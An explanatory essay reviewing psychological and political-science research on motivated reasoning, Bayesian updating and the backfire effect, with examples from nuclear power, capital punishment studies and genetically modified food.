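# Why factual evidence rarely changes public opinion on technology

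## What motivated reasoning is, and why it is hard to prove

Much public communication about technology assumes that people oppose a technology because they lack knowledge about it, and that they will accept it once informed. Critics call this assumption the deficit model. It implies three predictions that can be checked with survey data on technologies such as nuclear power, genetically modified food or artificial intelligence. People who know more about a technology should support it more. Supporters and opponents who read the same report should end up closer in their views. Opinions on a new technology that hardly anyone knows about should start out scattered and settle as people learn the facts.

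*Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning* (Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller, 2025), a review of the psychological literature, cites studies in which more information changed beliefs that people had a stake in, particularly where scientists clearly agreed, and other work in which more evidence, better explained, achieved little. Psychologists often attribute such failures to motivated reasoning, which is reasoning shaped by a wish to reach a particular conclusion as well as a wish to be accurate. Most people can remember an argument that seems to fit this description, but it is much harder to prove that it does.

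### Kunda's account

The psychologist Ziva Kunda gave the idea its standard form in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990). Kunda distinguished accuracy goals, where a person wants the right answer, whatever it is, from directional goals, where the person wants a particular answer. In Kunda's view, both kinds of goal work by influencing which beliefs and rules of inference people call up from memory. People with an accuracy goal tend to call up the ones that seem most appropriate to the problem, while people with a directional goal tend to call up the ones most likely to lead to the conclusion they want.

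Accuracy goals often help: in experiments, participants who were told they would have to justify their judgements to others relied less on first impressions and stereotypes. But these goals only help if people have a better method available and recognise it as better. In one experiment that Kunda reviews, participants who expected to justify their predictions predicted less accurately than the rest because they thought harder about irrelevant details.

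People with directional goals cannot believe whatever they like. They have to build a case that would persuade a dispassionate observer, and they believe the conclusion they want, as Kunda puts it, "only to the extent that reason permits". This limit makes the theory one of reasoning and not just of wishful thinking. But people don't notice that they have searched only part of what they know, and that they might have justified the opposite conclusion if they had wanted to.

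An experiment by Kunda and a colleague shows that motivation can bias people's judgments, but only as far as the evidence allows. Participants who expected to play a history trivia game first saw another player get a perfect score on sample questions. Some expected to play with him, others against him. Those who expected to play against him thought less of his knowledge of history, reasoning that the average student was good at this sort of thing and that luck played a large part. Yet even they rated him above average, because they could not dismiss the perfect score. Jonathan Haidt later compared intuition to an elephant and reasoning to a rider who mostly explains where the elephant has gone. Reasoning has more influence in Kunda's account, since people give up a conclusion they cannot justify.

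### Where bias can enter

People's wishes can bias their beliefs when they look for information, when they interpret it, and when they remember it. The evidence for these stages differs in quality. Hutmacher and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which people remembered welcome information better than unwelcome information, but the effect was small and varied considerably between studies. People also generally prefer sources that agree with them, in newspapers, online and in their choice of company, though this preference varies widely too. The wording of a search query can also partly determine which sources they see.

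Both results are hard to interpret because the opposite behaviour can also come from a motive. A committed opponent of nuclear power may read an industry report closely, and remember it well, in order to rebut it. Bias in how people interpret evidence is less ambiguous, and researchers have studied it most. People tend to judge the same evidence as stronger when it supports their view, a pattern psychologists call biased assimilation. It is less clear whether they apply different standards to evidence they like and evidence they dislike, or apply the same standards but don't bother to check the evidence they like. Hutmacher and colleagues think both could happen at once.

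### Beliefs, attitudes and answers

A factual belief is about what is true, while an attitude is being for or against something. Thinking that a nuclear plant emits little carbon dioxide while it runs is a factual belief, and wanting one built nearby is an attitude. Someone can learn the fact and still oppose the plant because of its cost, its waste or the company that would run it, without making any mistake. An information campaign can therefore succeed completely at teaching people the facts without changing the results of a poll that measures only support.

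Motivated reasoning is also hard to prove because what people report in surveys can differ from what they believe, as Druckman and McGrath (2018) warn in *The Evidence for Motivated Reasoning In Climate Change Preference Formation*. A respondent who does not know the answer to a factual question may give the answer she would prefer, or answer to show support for her party. This matters for backfire, the finding that some people move away from the conclusion that the evidence supports. According to Druckman and McGrath, nearly all the evidence for backfire in climate change research comes from studies of policy preferences, where a respondent who feels under pressure has some reason to exaggerate.

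### How far should evidence move anyone?

To call somebody's resistance to evidence unreasonable, one needs an idea of how far the evidence ought to have moved them. The usual yardstick is Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability that combines what a person thought before (the prior) with the strength of the new evidence. It is simplest in odds, where a probability of 80% becomes 4 to 1:

new odds = old odds × (probability of the evidence if the claim is true ÷ probability of the evidence if the claim is false)

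Suppose a supporter of a new reactor design thinks it is 80% likely to be safe, and a sceptic thinks it is 20% likely. An inspector then publishes a report that finds no fault. Such a report is three times as likely if the reactor is safe than if it is not, a figure statisticians call the likelihood ratio. Multiplying each person's odds by three moves the supporter from 4:1 to 12:1, or about 92%, and the sceptic from 1:4 to 3:4, or about 43%.

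Both have moved towards the evidence by the amount the rule requires, but they still disagree about whether the reactor is probably safe. This is parallel updating. The gap between them has narrowed from 60 percentage points to 49, but the supporter's odds are still sixteen times the sceptic's, as they were before the report. Three more independent reports of the same strength would make the sceptic about 95% confident that the reactor is safe. A poll taken the week of the first report, however, would show two camps, and an impatient observer might conclude that facts do not change opinions.

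That result depends on the sceptic accepting the ratio of three, which depends on what she thinks of the report's author. If she believes that this inspector passes every reactor, a clean report is equally likely whether or not the reactor is safe. The ratio is then one, and she stays at 20% however many reports arrive. If she believes that the inspector misleads on purpose, so that a clean report is only half as likely when the reactor is safe as when it is not, the ratio is one half. Her odds fall to 1:8 and her belief that the reactor is safe falls to about 11%, so the report backfires even though she follows Bayes' rule exactly.

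She may be misjudging the inspector, but suspicion is not in itself a fault in reasoning. Noor and Yang (2026), economists who study when apparently non-Bayesian behaviour has a Bayesian explanation, point out that taking information at face value may be irrational where misinformation is common and even academic findings often fail to replicate.

### Motive or distrust

A motive fits into the same arithmetic. In the model of Thaler (2020), in *The Fake News Effect*, a motivated reasoner uses Bayes' rule but behaves as if one extra signal had arrived, pointing towards whatever she would like to be true. In odds, that is one more number to multiply by. It equals one for a person with no stake in the answer. Applied to the reactor, with illustrative numbers, it gives the following:

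| The sceptic, who starts at 20% | Likelihood ratio | Motive factor | Product | Belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusts the inspector and has no stake | 3 | 1 | 3 | 43% |
| Thinks the inspector passes everything | 1 | 1 | 1 | 20% |
| Trusts the inspector but wants the reactor to be unsafe | 3 | 1/3 | 1 | 20% |
| Thinks the inspector misleads on purpose | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 11% |
| Trusts the inspector but badly wants the reactor to be unsafe | 3 | 1/6 | 1/2 | 11% |

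An experimenter who measures beliefs before and after the report sees only the last column, where the distrustful sceptic and the motivated one look the same, at 20% and again at 11%. Druckman and McGrath raise this identification problem about climate change. They argue that nearly all the published evidence fits equally well with people who want the truth but disagree about whom to believe, though they do not deny that people reason from motives.

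One study found that people who were certain about global warming later chose conservative media less often. They could have been seeking comfort, but they could equally have been seeking accuracy if they considered conservative media unreliable on the subject. Another study found that Democrats and Republicans drifted apart on climate policy between 2010 and 2014, which the researchers took as strong evidence of motivated reasoning. But the two groups may have been hearing different things from politicians they trusted during those years. These explanations are hard to separate because people tend to trust those who share their views, so what they want to hear is usually also what they find credible.

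In the 1970s, critics reinterpreted every supposed case of motivated reasoning as the effect of prior beliefs. Kunda, in answering them, conceded that the field's best-known experiment, a 1979 study of opinion on capital punishment, was open to that reading. She tried to rule it out in her own experiment, which used an article claiming that caffeine was dangerous for women. Women who drank a lot of caffeine were less convinced than women who drank little. Consumption made no difference among men, who presumably held similar prior beliefs about caffeine but had nothing to fear from the article. It also made no difference among women when the article described the risk as mild. The comparison with men depends on the assumption that their prior beliefs were similar, but the overall pattern is still hard to explain in purely Bayesian terms.

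Ditto (2019) responded to the same objection to a meta-analysis of political bias by saying that the analysis had deliberately used the studies least open to a Bayesian explanation, and that most scientists and laypeople regard those studies as demonstrations of bias. The careful selection of studies helps answer the objection, but the appeal to what most people think does not, because the critics argue that bias and Bayesian reasoning look alike.

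The distinction affects how a communicator should approach the sceptic. If she distrusts the inspector, a report from someone she does trust may persuade her. If she does not want the reactor to be safe, a better report will fail as the last one did, and the communicator has to start with what she stands to lose. People who want to be accurate can still come to believe false things. Druckman and McGrath describe an experiment in which both liberals and conservatives moved towards a climate conspiracy theory after watching a video promoting it, which suggests that they were open to new information but were misled by it.

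### Experiments that try to separate the two

Asking people how much they trust a source does not solve the problem, because people can reasonably trust a source more when it agrees with them, even if they have no wish for their view to be true. Suppose a source is either always right or always wrong, with even chances of each, and a person is 80% sure of a claim. By Bayes' rule, she should consider the source 80% likely to be reliable if it agrees with her and 20% likely if it disagrees.

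Thaler's experiment removes this effect by using messages that neither agree nor disagree with what the participant thinks. About 1,000 Americans answered factual questions on politically charged topics such as crime, refugees and climate change. For each question, they gave a number they considered equally likely to be too high or too low. A message then told them that the true answer was higher, or lower, than their number. They had to judge whether the message more likely came from "True News", which was always right, or "Fake News", which was always wrong. Since participants considered both directions equally likely, both sources were equally likely to send either message (a likelihood ratio of exactly one). The message therefore gave no information about its source, and a Bayesian would give the same rating to either message.

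Participants instead rated messages that suited their party 9 percentage points more likely to be true news than messages that did not, with a standard error of 0.6 points. The effect was statistically significant on eight of the nine political topics, and a second experiment a year later reproduced the main results. The messages also pushed people's estimates further from the average, although they contained no information. This is about as clean a demonstration of motive as the field has, but the effect is modest. Near the middle of the scale, a 9-point gap is equivalent to multiplying the odds by about 1.2 for a welcome message and dividing them by 1.2 for an unwelcome one, whereas the sceptic in the reactor example needed a factor of three to cancel a single report. Partisans showed larger effects, and Thaler's topics did not include a contested technology.

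People seldom receive information as a message about their own median guess. In *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?*, Little and Nunnari (2025) developed a test meant to work with ordinary political arguments. It relies on the order in which people see a party's endorsement and an argument. A Bayesian should reach the same belief in either order, because multiplication gives the same product in any order. Order should matter to a motivated reader, because she can dismiss an argument for being on the wrong side only if she already knows which side she is on when she reads it. The test builds on an earlier formal analysis by Little, which explains why beliefs based on wishes and beliefs based on real information respond to new evidence in much the same way.

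In their first study, 1,500 Democrats and Republicans judged six real ballot propositions, reading in random order which party's politicians backed each one and a reason for or against it. Participants showed all the familiar signs of bias. They rated reasons that fitted their prior view about ten points higher on a 100-point scale, and an endorsement from their own party moved them more than twice as much as a favourable reason. But the order in which they read the information made no detectable difference. In the second study, the experimenters left out endorsements and assigned participants to argue for or against a proposition. When participants learned their side only after reading the information, those arguing in favour were about 7% more likely than those arguing against to say they would vote for the proposition. The difference was nearly 12% when participants knew their side from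 the start.

Little and Nunnari conclude that motivated reasoning about politics is less common than most people believe and arises mainly when people are in an argumentative frame of mind. That may be too strong, because to randomise the endorsements they had to choose propositions with supporters and opponents in both parties, which excluded the issues where party loyalty is strongest. They also acknowledge that a motive would produce no order effect if it had already shaped a person's prior and had no further influence. Still, the contrast between their two studies is hard to explain unless arguing triggers motivated reasoning.

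In that second study, as in Kunda's trivia game, the experimenters assigned the motive at random. Merola, in *What Shapes Political Information Processing?*, reports that scholars now mostly agree that a successful test must do this, and argues that earlier attempts had not done it cleanly. Druckman and McGrath single out one attempt, which concerned a 2007 American energy law. Participants read the same facts about the law, with an endorsement from Democrats, from Republicans or from nobody. Without further instructions, they supported the law when their own party endorsed it and opposed it when the other party did. When they expected to have to justify their position on the law, the endorsements no longer mattered. Druckman and McGrath caution that another group, which had to justify its party loyalty, may simply have taken that as an invitation to show support for their party.

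The Bayesian defence explains why people are hard on strong evidence that contradicts them. In *Believe What You Will*, a University of British Columbia dissertation, Jettinghoff (2025) asked whether they are also too easy on weak evidence that suits them. In four studies, participants were more willing to count an anecdote, or one non-expert's opinion, as evidence when it favoured what they preferred to believe. Jettinghoff argues that the Bayesian account does not explain this. It explains part of it, though, because a person who judges speakers by whether they agree with her will also find a non-expert who agrees with her more reliable. When asked about their standards, many people approved of letting social, emotional and above all moral considerations influence what they believe about facts. Those who approved of social and emotional bias went on to show a self-serving bias, and those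 who disapproved did not. If that finding holds up, some people can engage in motivated reasoning without Kunda's illusion of objectivity.

The same ambiguity appears in AI agents. Yang (2026), in *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents*, found that agents drew different conclusions from identical data when the labels differed. Those conclusions were mostly in line with the agents' priors, and Yang described the evidence of any effect beyond priors as suggestive.

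### What remains open

Hutmacher and colleagues organise their review around three questions that decades of research have left unsettled. One is the identification problem. They see promise in a 2024 study that separately measured what participants believed about a policy and whether they supported it, then asked them to judge the quality of a fictitious study, with or without knowing its results. Beliefs and wishes both contributed to bias in these judgements. The design still does not fully separate the two, since people may believe a policy works because they like it, or like it because they believe it works.

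A pleasant answer does not seem to be enough to trigger motivated reasoning, according to *Good News Is Not a Sufficient Condition for Motivated Reasoning* (2020), which uses Thaler's method to find out which questions engage people's motives at all. Hutmacher and colleagues think that relevance to a person's identity is the best candidate for the trigger. They discuss a proposal to study the worldviews or loyalties that underlie "surface attitudes", such as a view on one climate policy. On that account, information often fails to change attitudes because it does not address the underlying worldview or loyalty. But these are poor predictors of an individual's attitudes. Many conservatives favour climate policy, and the link between a worldview and a particular issue can be strong in one country and barely present in another.

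The remaining question is which mental processes are involved, including whether careful thinkers are less prone to bias or just better at defending what they already believe. *Bayesian or biased?* compared people's beliefs after they received new information with the beliefs Bayes' rule would produce, and the more analytic participants came closer to that benchmark. Other studies have found the reverse.

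No experiment can resolve the underlying disagreement about what unbiased reasoning would look like. One view is that people usually have grounds for their convictions, so it is rational for them to expect flaws in an argument that contradicts those convictions. The other is that a study's quality does not depend on its result, so people should not let the result affect how they judge it. Hutmacher and colleagues suggest that the dispute may matter less in practice than it seems, because a society in which people read the same evidence differently has a problem whether or not each of them is being rational. But it matters a good deal to someone publishing a safety report whether readers dislike the conclusion or do not trust the inspector.

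## The capital punishment experiment and the search for backfire

The 1979 study of capital punishment, which Kunda conceded was open to a Bayesian reading, is also the main source of the more alarming idea that evidence can push people with opposed views further apart. Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979), the psychologists who ran it, predicted this outcome because, if people accept evidence for the conclusion they already favour and pick holes in the rest, mixed findings should leave both sides surer than before. Later work has confirmed the first part of that prediction much better than the second. People do judge evidence for their own side more favourably, but evidence they dislike seldom pushes their views further in the opposite direction.

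### The experiment

*Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?* (Guess and Coppock, 2018), which reports a later rerun of the experiment, describes the original procedure in an appendix. Lord and colleagues first surveyed 151 Stanford undergraduates in class, asking whether they supported the death penalty, whether they thought it deterred crime, and whether they thought the research backed their view. They then selected 48 students whose answers were strong and consistent, 24 in favour and 24 against.

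Each of the 48 participants read about two studies that the experimenters had invented, one concluding that the death penalty deters murder and the other that it does not. The studies also used different methods. One compared states before and after they adopted the penalty, and the other compared neighbouring states with and without it. The experimenters varied which method was paired with which conclusion.

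The rerun kept the original wording almost unchanged, so its materials show roughly what the students read. In one version, researchers compared ten pairs of neighbouring states, and in eight of them the murder rate was higher in the state with the death penalty. Critics objected that ten other pairs might have given the opposite result, and the fictitious researchers replied with ten new pairs, seven of which gave the same result. The study sounded respectable, but a determined reader could find plenty to object to.

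The students first received a card with only the result of one study. They rated, on a scale from −8 to 8, how far it had changed their view of the death penalty and their belief in deterrence. A second card described the study's method and criticisms of it. The students rated how well the researchers had done the study and how convincing it was, explained their answers in writing, and rated the change in their views again. They then repeated these steps with the other study.

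Supporters of the death penalty gave the study that found deterrence an average of 1.5 for quality and the other study −1.6. Opponents gave the same studies −2.1 and −0.3. Each side rated the study that supported its view more highly, which is called biased assimilation, although opponents gave even that study a slightly negative rating. By the end, supporters reported having moved 1.5 points further in favour of the death penalty, and opponents 1.7 points further against it. Their reported beliefs about deterrence moved apart by similar amounts.

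After seeing only the result cards, both groups reported moving in the direction of each study. Supporters moved 1.3 points up after one and 0.7 down after the other, and opponents moved 0.4 up and 0.9 down. After reading the methods and criticisms, however, supporters reported that both studies had made them more favourable, and opponents reported that both had made them less so. The extra detail seems to have given them reasons to dispute the results they disagreed with.

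Two of the original experimenters later wrote, in *The Hostile Media Phenomenon* (Vallone, Ross and Lepper, 1985), that students noticed obvious flaws and used them to discount a result only when it contradicted their beliefs. Edwards and Smith (1996) tested this explanation and found that people spend longer scrutinising arguments that contradict their beliefs, and judge them weaker. In *Considering the opposite*, Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984) proposed that the bias comes from failing to think about possibilities at odds with one's present view, not necessarily from a wish to protect a belief. If so, prompting people to think about those possibilities should reduce the bias.

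Biased assimilation also affects how people see the source of information. Vallone and colleagues showed 144 Stanford students the same television news coverage of a 1982 massacre in Beirut. Pro-Arab and pro-Israeli students each thought it favoured the other side. On a nine-point scale where 5 meant fair and higher numbers meant bias in favour of Israel, the pro-Arab students rated the programmes 6.7 and the pro-Israeli students rated them 2.9. People on both sides of a dispute about technology could likewise see a balanced report as biased against them.

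### What reported change leaves out

Critics most often object that Lord and colleagues asked students how much their views had changed, instead of measuring those views on the same scale before and after. A student who supports the death penalty and has just written an essay attacking a study that contradicts her view may say she now supports it more strongly, when she is really restating which side she is on.

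Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993) found polarisation in reported attitudes to capital punishment, and generally more of it among people with extreme views. But according to Guess and Coppock, no replication that measured attitudes before and after has found it. Kuhn and Lao (1996), in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, distinguished between people who moved from a moderate position to an extreme one and people who started out neutral and took a side. They counted only the first group as polarised, and found that this happened, but infrequently.

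Psychologists measure biased assimilation by how people rate evidence, so a harsh rating also does not prove that the evidence had no effect. A reader can think a study is poor and still shift slightly towards its conclusion, a point Guess and Coppock take from *Misperceptions About Perceptual Bias* (Gerber and Green, 1999).

Guess and Coppock think the lack of a comparison group was a more serious flaw. Every student read one study on each side. To find out whether evidence of deterrence makes opponents of capital punishment more opposed, an experimenter has to compare opponents who saw it with similar opponents who saw something else.

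Suppose opponents of the death penalty report a shift of −3 after reading a mixed pair of studies, −4 after two studies that find no deterrent effect, and −2 after two that find one. All three groups report moving against the death penalty, but the evidence of deterrence left opponents two points more favourable to it than the evidence against deterrence would have. An experimenter who ran only the mixed group would interpret the −3 as polarisation.

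### The rerun

Guess and Coppock recruited participants online and kept those with clear and consistent views. *Errata On Guess and Coppock (2020)* gives the corrected number of participants as 686. Of these, 287 supported the death penalty and 395 opposed it. The experimenters randomly assigned them to six groups, and each participant read two studies. At one extreme, both studies found that the death penalty deterred crime. At the other, both found that it increased crime. Some of the pairs in between included inconclusive studies.

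One group of 118 people read the same mixed pair that the students read in 1979 and gave much the same answers. The figures below are averages on the scale from −8 to 8.

| | Supporters, 1979 | Supporters, rerun | Opponents, 1979 | Opponents, rerun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of the study that found deterrence | 1.5 | 4.0 | −2.1 | −0.6 |
| Quality of the study that did not | −1.6 | 0.8 | −0.3 | 2.3 |
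| Reported change in support for the death penalty | 1.5 | 2.6 | −1.7 | −3.1 |
| Reported change in belief in deterrence | 1.4 | 2.8 | −1.8 | −3.5 |

The reported changes are larger in the rerun, perhaps only because participants answered with an on-screen slider. So the original result replicates, and the disagreement is about what it means.

Comparing the randomly assigned groups gives a different result. The experimenters also measured beliefs and attitudes directly, on seven-point scales. Guess and Coppock estimate that replacing two studies against deterrence with two in favour raised belief in deterrence by about one point among both supporters and opponents of capital punishment. Both sides moved towards the evidence they received. Guess and Coppock reached the same conclusion when they compared the groups' self-reported changes instead, which suggests that the 1979 study was misleading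 more because it lacked a comparison group than because it relied on self-reports.

They ran two other experiments on the same principle. In the first, 2,122 Americans from a nationally representative panel gave their views on gun control in June 2016, shortly after a mass shooting in Orlando. Some saw charts from an invented study in which states with stricter gun laws had fewer gun deaths and assaults, and others saw charts showing the reverse. Neither version changed an overall index of policy preferences much. But among people who had supported stricter laws, the charts unfavourable to gun control reduced that support by about seven percentage points, whereas a backfire effect would have increased it.

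In the other experiment, 1,169 participants watched short videos about the minimum wage. Compared with one video on each side, two videos in favour of an increase raised supporters' preferred minimum wage by about $1.40 an hour, and two against lowered it by about $1.70. Opponents moved in the same directions by roughly $0.60 and $0.70, although the $0.60 estimate is imprecise. The effects were weaker but still detectable at least ten days later.

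Across the three experiments, 23 of 24 estimates were in the direction of the evidence. Guess and Coppock conclude that people with opposed views mostly update in parallel, and Coppock later named a book after the idea, *Persuasion in Parallel*. As in the reactor example, everyone can learn from a report and still disagree.

Supporters' and opponents' beliefs about deterrence moved largely in parallel, but their attitudes to the death penalty did so less closely. The same swap of studies moved supporters' attitudes by about 0.7 points and opponents' by about 0.2. Opponents started near the bottom of the scale and could hardly become more opposed, but they barely became less opposed either, despite having plenty of room to do so.

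The experiments also cannot rule out backfire, because a few people may have moved against the evidence even when the average moved with it. Guess and Coppock also acknowledge that online participants may be unusually eager to please, and that people trading insults with opponents may respond differently from people reading a summary on their own.

### The search for backfire

Lord and colleagues gave people mixed evidence. The stronger claim, that simply correcting a false belief can entrench it, comes mainly from Nyhan and Reifler's *When Corrections Fail* (2010). In four experiments in 2005 and 2006, participants read mock news articles containing a politician's misleading claim, and some participants' articles also included a correction. Nyhan and Reifler chose this format because people usually get facts from news reports that quote both sides, and rarely from a source they regard as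 certain to be right.

The corrections often failed to reduce false beliefs in the group most inclined to hold them, and in several cases they strengthened those beliefs. In the best-known case, about the Iraq war, conservatives who read that Iraq had not had weapons of mass destruction became more likely to believe that it had. Nyhan and Reifler suggest that people who argue hard enough against a correction can end up with more arguments in mind for their own view than they started with.

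They did not expect this to happen every time. In their second round of experiments, they found evidence that people sympathetic to the belief about Iraq's weapons gave it up more readily, as one would expect once a claim is widely discredited. The first samples were also small. According to *5 Things You Should Know About the “Backfire Effect”*, a post on the blog Graph Paper Diaries, they consisted of 130 college students, a quarter of them conservative. Only some of those conservatives, who numbered about 30, read the correction.

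Two other political scientists, Wood and Porter, then looked for backfire on a far larger scale. In their first round, they showed 8,100 people corrections of politicians' claims on 36 topics and found backfire only on the correction about Iraq's weapons (Poynter, 2016). It disappeared when they worded that correction more simply. Their finished paper, *The Elusive Backfire Effect* (2017), covers five experiments, more than 10,100 people and 52 issues, and concludes that no correction reliably triggered backfire.

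The corrections also worked on most people who had a political reason to resist them. According to the Mind Hacks blog post *The backfire effect is elusive* (2018), they produced a significant change in factual beliefs on 85% of issues among liberals, 96% among moderates and 83% among conservatives. People resisted somewhat more when the correction contradicted a politician on their own side, but the difference was not large.

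Some findings of backfire have survived replication. Guess and Coppock cite an experiment in which correcting a myth about vaccines made people who were already wary of them less willing to vaccinate, and a second study that found the same. The effect was on people's intentions, which fits Druckman and McGrath's observation that backfire over climate change shows up mostly in policy preferences. A correction might persuade someone that one side effect is a myth while reminding her of her other fears about vaccines.

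Nyhan now agrees with the critics about how common backfire is. In *Why “backfire effects” do not explain the durability of political misperceptions* (2021), Nyhan argues that later research and press coverage exaggerated how widely the finding applied, and that corrections usually make people's beliefs at least somewhat more accurate. Nyhan instead attributes the persistence of false beliefs to politicians and media that keep repeating them and tie them to group identity, and recommends paying more attention to those intermediaries and less to supplying the public with information.

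### When people accept the fact

People who accept a correction may still not change their opinion on policy. As with the nuclear plant, this is not necessarily a sign of bias. Lilley and Wheaton (2024), in *Are Preconceptions Postconceptions?*, got around this difficulty by asking people how much a fact would matter to them if it were true.

They surveyed 2,000 Americans on nine issues, including gun control, climate change and taxes on the richest 1%, with each person answering on five. For each issue, participants first guessed a relevant statistic. One group then simply gave its opinions. A second group learned the true figure before giving its opinions. A third group said what it would think under each of three possible figures, one of which was the true one.

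UCLA Anderson Review's *Closely Held Political Beliefs Often Immune to Conflicting Information* describes the question on crime. Participants read that the two largest American cities with Democratic mayors, New York and Los Angeles, had 6.7 murders per 100,000 people in 2020. They then guessed the rate in the two largest cities with Republican mayors, Jacksonville and Fort Worth, which was 13.5. People who considered that figure hypothetically said it would make them think much better of Democratic mayors' policies. People who learned that it was true gave the same opinions as those who had learned nothing.

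The same pattern held when Lilley and Wheaton combined all nine issues. People said facts would change their opinions, but receiving those facts did not detectably change the average opinion. The gap between predicted and actual change came mostly from facts that were awkward for the participant's own party, and it appeared among both Democrats and Republicans. On individual issues, where the samples were smaller, the gap was statistically significant for five of the nine.

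Distrust is a poor explanation, because the real and hypothetical figures came from the same named source. Motivated reasoning is a possible explanation, but so is the design of the questions. People who see three possible figures in a row may feel invited to give three different answers, and so exaggerate how much any of them would matter. That alone would not explain why awkward facts produced the larger gap, but the way Lilley and Wheaton classified facts might. They classed a fact as awkward when it was further from what people in that party had guessed, so awkward facts were also more surprising, and people had more room to overstate how they would respond.

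The experiment also tested a remedy. At the end of the survey, people in the hypothetical group learned the true figure and gave their actual opinions. On a question where they had already said how that figure would affect their answer, they mostly kept to what they had said. On a closely related question, where they had made no commitment, the gap was nearly as large as before. A week later, the gap had partly returned even on the first question.

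The result was very different in the minimum wage experiment, where opinions moved by a dollar or more. The most likely reason is that Guess and Coppock showed people two videos arguing for or against a policy, whereas Lilley and Wheaton gave them one number and left them to work out what it implied.

Nyhan and Reifler review several earlier studies of single facts, which had mixed results. Correcting people's inflated estimates of the number of immigrants in the United States had little effect on their attitudes to immigration, but in other studies, facts about crime, foreign aid and schools changed opinions on policy. In another, a set of facts about welfare made no difference to the views of Illinois residents. When the same researchers instead asked students how much of the national budget went on welfare and how much should, and then immediately told them the true share, the students'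 opinions changed. Like the participants who had committed themselves in advance, these students had said what they wanted before they heard the fact, which may have made it harder to ignore.

Nyhan and Reifler note that several of these studies are hard to interpret because the researchers did not check whether people had believed the facts. The capital punishment rerun measured both belief in deterrence and support for the death penalty. When opponents of the penalty read two studies supporting deterrence instead of two against it, their belief in deterrence rose by a full point more, but their support for the penalty rose by less than a quarter of a point. Many of them presumably opposed executions for reasons that had little to do with the murder rate.

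People with stronger political views may also be harder to persuade. *Facts Won't Save Us* (Kossowska and Knorr, 2026) describes experiments in Poland, published by Kossowska and colleagues in 2025, in which participants read strong arguments against their own beliefs. Some of these beliefs were political, on subjects such as abortion, immigration and LGBTQ+ rights, and others were not. People near the political centre revised their beliefs most, and people towards either end revised them less. This difference was greater for political beliefs. People on the right were slightly more willing to change their beliefs than people on the left, contrary to the old idea that conservatives are more rigid.

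Kossowska and Knorr attribute the resistance to identity: giving up a political belief can feel like giving up part of oneself. But greater confidence would produce some of the same pattern. By Bayes' rule, an argument with a likelihood ratio of one third lowers 60% confidence to 33%, but 95% confidence only to 86%. If people at the extremes are surer of their beliefs, they should move less on a rating scale even when they give the argument the same weight.

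## Genetically modified food and the elephant-and-rider model

People who are surer of a view are less swayed by a good argument, but on genetically modified (GM) food, their confidence can hardly have come from study. Scientists make GM food by altering the genes of a plant or animal directly, for example by inserting genes that keep tomatoes fresh for longer. In a 2013 American survey, over half of respondents said they knew little or nothing about GM food, and 66% had never discussed it, according to the National Research Council's *Public Engagement on Genetically Modified Organisms* (2015). Yet only 37% of American adults in a 2015 poll thought it safe to eat, compared with 88% of the members of a large scientific association, the widest gap on any issue in the poll. Party loyalty doesn't explain the public's view either, because American opinion on GM food hardly varies between left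 and right.

Another possibility is that opposition starts with a feeling and people find reasons for it afterwards. This is the idea behind Jonathan Haidt's elephant-and-rider model.

### Haidt's model

Haidt (2001) argued in *The Emotional Dog and its Rational Tail* that intuition usually produces moral judgments and reasoning comes afterwards. This contradicted psychologists who thought people reach moral judgments by weighing harm, rights and fairness. Haidt defined a moral intuition as a judgment that appears in the mind suddenly, with a feeling of approval or disapproval and no awareness of the steps that led to it. Moral reasoning is slower, takes effort and has steps that a person can notice. It mostly begins when somebody asks for a justification, and people then look for arguments to defend the judgment they have already made.

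Suppose a shopper recoils at the idea of a GM tomato. In Haidt's model, her recoil is already a judgment. She then looks for arguments that support it and repeats them to her friends. Her arguments may change their minds, but Haidt thinks they do so by giving her friends a new feeling about the tomato rather than through logic. Her friends can also influence her without arguing, because people tend to pick up the judgments of those they like.

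Haidt describes two ways an opponent of GM food could change her mind alone. She could reason her way to the opposite view, which Haidt expects to be rare and to happen mainly when her first intuition is weak. Or she could imagine the question from someone else's position, such as a parent whose child is going blind for lack of vitamin A, which one type of GM rice could supply. She would then have two competing intuitions. The model gives reasoning a role, but mainly in conversation.

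Haidt offered the model as a plausible alternative, not an established fact, since much of the evidence came from research on other kinds of judgment. He meant it as a description of how people make moral judgments, not as advice, and acknowledged that people who follow their moral intuitions can do great damage in public policy.

Jonathan Haidt used the image of a rider on an elephant in *The Happiness Hypothesis* (2006) and *The Righteous Mind* (2012). The food journalist Tamar Haspel applied it to GM food at a National Research Council workshop. The elephant stands for a person's intuitions, emotions, values and loyalties, and the rider for the part that analyses facts. One person likes the idea of feeding more people more efficiently, while another recoils from moving genes between species. In either case, the rider has trouble turning the elephant once it has set off.

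In *The Righteous Mind*, Haidt also borrows a distinction from the psychologist Thomas Gilovich to describe how the rider treats evidence. People who want to believe a claim ask "Can I believe it?" and accept it if they find a single supporting study, while people who would rather not believe it ask "Must I believe it?" and reject it if they find a single flaw. The students in the capital punishment experiment seem to have read the evidence this way. Haidt cites that experiment as support, but he also takes from it the idea that argument can push opponents further apart, an effect that later experiments have mostly failed to find.

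### Judgments without reasons

The best-known evidence for the model is how people respond to a story about a brother and sister, Julie and Mark, who decide to have sex once while travelling together. They use two forms of contraception, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards. Most people who hear the story immediately say it was wrong, and then look for reasons. They mention inbreeding, until they remember the contraception, or emotional damage, which the story rules out. Many finally say they can't explain it but just know it's wrong. Haidt calls this moral dumbfounding.

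In an earlier study, Haidt and two colleagues asked Americans and Brazilians about offensive but harmless acts, such as eating one's own dead pet dog. Most participants said that nobody was hurt but condemned the act anyway. Their expected discomfort at watching the act predicted their verdicts better than any harm they saw in it. A later study of sexual morality found the same among liberals and conservatives, although according to Haidt's summary, conservatives were more often dumbfounded.

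The psychologist Edward Royzman and colleagues objected in 2015 that people who condemn Julie and Mark do have reasons. Many participants did not believe the story's premise that no harm would follow, because they thought sex between siblings was likely to end badly. Like the sceptic who doubts the reactor inspector, they had a reason for their judgement, but the experimenter had ruled it out. The objection is weaker against the study of the dead dog, where most participants themselves said that nobody was hurt.

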